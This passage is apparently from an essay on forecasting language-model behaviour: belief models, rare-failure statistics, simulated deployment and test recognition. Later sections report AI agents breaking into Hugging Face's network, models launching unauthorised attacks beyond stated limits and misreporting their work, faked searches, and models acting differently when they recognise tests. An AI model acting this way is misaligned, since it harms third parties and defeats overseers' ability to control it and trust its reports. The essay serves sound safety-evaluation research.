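A model's statements about the world can be much better guides to its decisions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three fields. The models had to judge whether a patient had kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result. Three questions were about how likely something was, and thirteen required a decision, such as whether to test the patient.

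Smolin and Wilder supposed that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. If the instructions say to act when the probability is above *τ*, the chance *P* that the model acts is:

logit *P* = *α* + *β*(logit *z* − logit *τ*)

where logit *p* means ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). The constant *β* measures how sharply the model's decisions change around the threshold, and *α* shifts the threshold up or down. With *α* = 0, *β* = 3 and a threshold of one third, a model whose belief is 0.5 has an 89 per cent chance of testing the patient. If its belief is 0.2, the chance is 11 per cent.

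The researchers hid some answers, inferred *z* from the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They predicted decisions from answers to the probability questions, and vice versa. For the most capable models, these predictions put two cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time and accounted for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the variance.

Smolin and Wilder then tried to predict answers in forms and fields that the equation had not been fitted to. An instruction to act above a probability of one third, for example, is equivalent to a bet that wins two points or loses one, or to a rule that missing a case is twice as bad as a false alarm. They fitted the equation to two of these three forms and predicted answers in the third, or fitted it in two fields and predicted decisions in a third field. Predictions for the most capable models still accounted for about 60 to 80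 per cent of the variance, but those for weaker models were much worse. Weaker models often accepted the bet only at a higher probability than the one at which they made the same decision when it was worded differently.

This is good evidence that one underlying state can produce many different responses, including some in an unfamiliar form. But the forecaster still needs some of the model's answers about the same patient or player, and all the tasks were single questions. A long task with tools would give the model many more chances to change its approach.

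The belief also does not fully exist before the model starts reasoning. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times and give several probabilities after each line of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the lines of reasoning. A defender of the creative view could say that the model partly formed the belief while reasoning, though the weights and the sampling seed together would still have determined it.

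### One conversation in ten thousand

Some responses are too rare for ordinary testing to show. Suppose that in one conversation out of 10,000, the hotel's model gives a guest another guest's room number. The chance that this happens at least once in 1,000 independent tests is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.095

The manager therefore has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need about 30,000 tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. After 1,000 tests without a failure, she can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000.

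If a hotel chain then uses the model in a million conversations, it should expect about 100 failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the same rule, multiplying the failure rate by the number of uses, and assumes that the uses are independent. If they were not independent but the overall rate were the same, the average would still be 100, but the failures could come in clumps, as with the hundred dogs and the loud announcement.

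Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used a small test to forecast rare harmful answers. A question that gets a harmless answer in one attempt might still get a harmful one once in a thousand attempts, so they estimated the probability of a harmful answer for each question and measured how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added questions. If *p* is the highest probability expected among *n* questions, −ln(−ln *p*) rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. A theorem about the largest values in big samples gives some reason to expect this.

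In the following invented example, the tester has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others:

| Questions | Highest probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 3 |

The probabilities are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻², 10⁻¹ and 10⁻⁰·⁵, so the exponent halves with each tenfold increase in questions. No question seen so far produces harmful answers often, but the trend suggests that one will turn up.

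Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 per cent of the time. Across all combinations of sizes, the figure was 72 per cent. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer who had seen only harmless answers would still learn a lot from such a forecast. The line depends on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so a few unrepresentative questions can change its slope.

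The method also assumes that the test questions and the later ones come from the same source. A forecast based on questions about dogs and cats can cover a much larger number of such questions, but it gives little help if guests start asking about something else. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the source changes, as it could if people adapt their questions to the model.

To make testing more realistic, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model and had an unreleased model write the next reply (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). They forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the results from real use, although they had updated their software after the release. Together with forecasts for two earlier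 models, these forecasts correlated with the real rates at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming the same rates as the previous model gave an equally good forecast overall. The simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds. It was more useful for kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was more accurate for 8 of 11.

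The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. This fits Popper's idea that a chance belongs to a whole arrangement, since the model was the same in both.

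### When a model can recognise a test

Realistic questions also matter because a model may be able to tell a traditional test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every group of traditional tests as tests, but only about 5 per cent of real conversations. Many of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying the model out or doing schoolwork.

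Suppose a model recognises 99 per cent of tests, and misbehaves in 1 per cent of the situations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. In 1,000 tests, it will treat only about 10 as real, so the chance of seeing any misbehaviour is again about one in ten. Its expected rate of misbehaviour is 1 in 10,000 in tests but close to 1 in 100 in real use.

Running more tests that a model recognises does little to show how it will behave elsewhere. A model that always behaves well and one that behaves well only when it recognises a test will give the same answers in those tests, so the answers don't make either explanation more likely. Philosophers who study dispositions would call such a test a mask, because it hides any tendency to behave badly without removing it.

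A model may be able to recognise tests without using that ability. Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that GPT-5.2 wrote before answering. In two groups of tests for bad intentions and cheating, the model explicitly considered that it was being tested in 1.2 to 26.8 per cent of samples, compared with 0.018 per cent in real use. Its reasoning in those tests was also more often judged to have affected its decision. A model that thinks it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Either change makes the result weaker evidence about real use. The simulated conversations had rates of test awareness close to those in real conversations.

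### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into its network over a weekend. The company did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI then announced that the agents were its own, as described in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI later explained that the agents were being tested on their cybersecurity skills, with reduced safeguards. An internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol had mainly driven the incident. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents' actions did not fit the goals of their assigned tasks.

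OpenAI's technical report lists two earlier signs. In May, agents used a piece of shared software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July, agents compromised the same software and caused an outage. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

After May, a forecaster could have written "gets round the limits of its test environment" in the agents' file, just as the guide dog's trainer noted the dog's habit of blocking. The July outage would have supported that note, and the intrusion fits it. Nobody could have predicted from the note that Hugging Face would be the target, but OpenAI didn't need to know that to tighten its controls. So OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of intrusion from evidence it already had. It is harder to judge how strongly the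 evidence pointed that way, because that would also mean counting the odd incidents that led to nothing.

The case also shows why tests of single agents can mislead. More than 1,000 agents were involved, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. Agents that communicate aren't independent, so a low rate of misconduct in agents working alone is weak evidence of what many agents will do together.

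### The model that OpenAI did not release

In the other case, tests led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026, that September. In internal tests, the model sometimes did more than it had permission to do and did not accurately report what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

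Britain's AI Security Institute had already found something similar in the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. Eastern Eye reports that the model carried out unauthorised attacks in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In some runs GPT-6 Astra continued after being told that anything not listed was off limits. The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and warned that the model's awareness of being in a simulation could have affected some of its behaviour.

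These results gave good reason to expect that the next model would also have trouble staying within its limits, but much less reason to expect that it would misreport its work to users. Assuming the same rate as last time would not have worked well for these models either, since the rate rose more than fourfold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

The new model was also better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. A single tendency to keep going may explain both the improvement and the problem, but this is only a guess because OpenAI hasn't found the cause. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will build later versions on the same base model. Those versions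 could inherit the tendency if it comes from the base model, but if it comes from the training done afterward, changing that training may be enough to prevent it.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of a forecast about how it would behave with the public, so nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. If companies shelve the models that do worst in tests, it will also be harder to learn from released models how well bad test results predict bad behaviour.

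### What each view advises

On the dispositional view, the main task is to find broad tendencies before a new situation brings them out. The hotel manager should test whether the model makes unauthorised promises about refunds, parking and late departures as well as tortoises. A developer can look for tendencies by fine-tuning a similar model first, and should repeat the safety tests after every round of training, including rounds that look harmless. Hunter and colleagues found some support for looking at broad tendencies. Much of the variation in the traits they studied fell into three groups that recurred in all three models. One group joined power-seeking with narcissism and flattery. But self-preservation belonged to none of the groups, so testing one trait from each would have missed it.

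If chance matters most, whether in the world or only in the sampling, a tester should sample repeatedly and forecast rates. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) separates work on rare inputs from work on rare draws, and this distinction affects how she should spread her samples. Suppose she can collect 1,000 answers. If every email has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a bad answer, she has a 63 per cent chance of seeing one, however she divides the tests. But if one email in 1,000 *always* gets a bad answer, 1,000 different emails still give her a 63 per cent chance, while ten emails tried 100 times each give her only 1 per cent. It is therefore safer to start with 1,000 different emails. If one gets a bad answer, she can repeat it to find out whether that answer was a rare draw.

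The creative view implies that some responses won't appear in any forecast, so people should limit a model's first uses and watch them closely. They can do this without being able to describe the new response in advance. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster couldn't have described the wheel without inventing it, but his neighbours could have seen the first cart rolling. Similarly, OpenAI did not forecast calculator hacking before it appeared in GPT-5.1, but people could recognise it once they had examples. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated search of simulated conversations would have detected it before release.

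Limits matter because it takes time to notice a failure and stop the model. Suppose this takes a day, and one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong. If the model handles 1,000 conversations a day, it will cause on average 0.1 further failures before somebody switches it off. At a million conversations a day, it will cause 100. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run stopped only about two and a half hours later. (The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra.)

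That incident and the intrusion at Hugging Face both happened before any public release. A model can first respond to a new situation during training or testing, so limits and monitoring have to start there. This makes realistic testing harder, because a model with access to live systems could cause the damage that the testers are trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues deal with this by having another language model imitate the replies of outside tools. When they gave the imitating model the original conversation, the code and records of earlier replies, a third model could no longer tell the imitated replies from real ones much better than by guessing.
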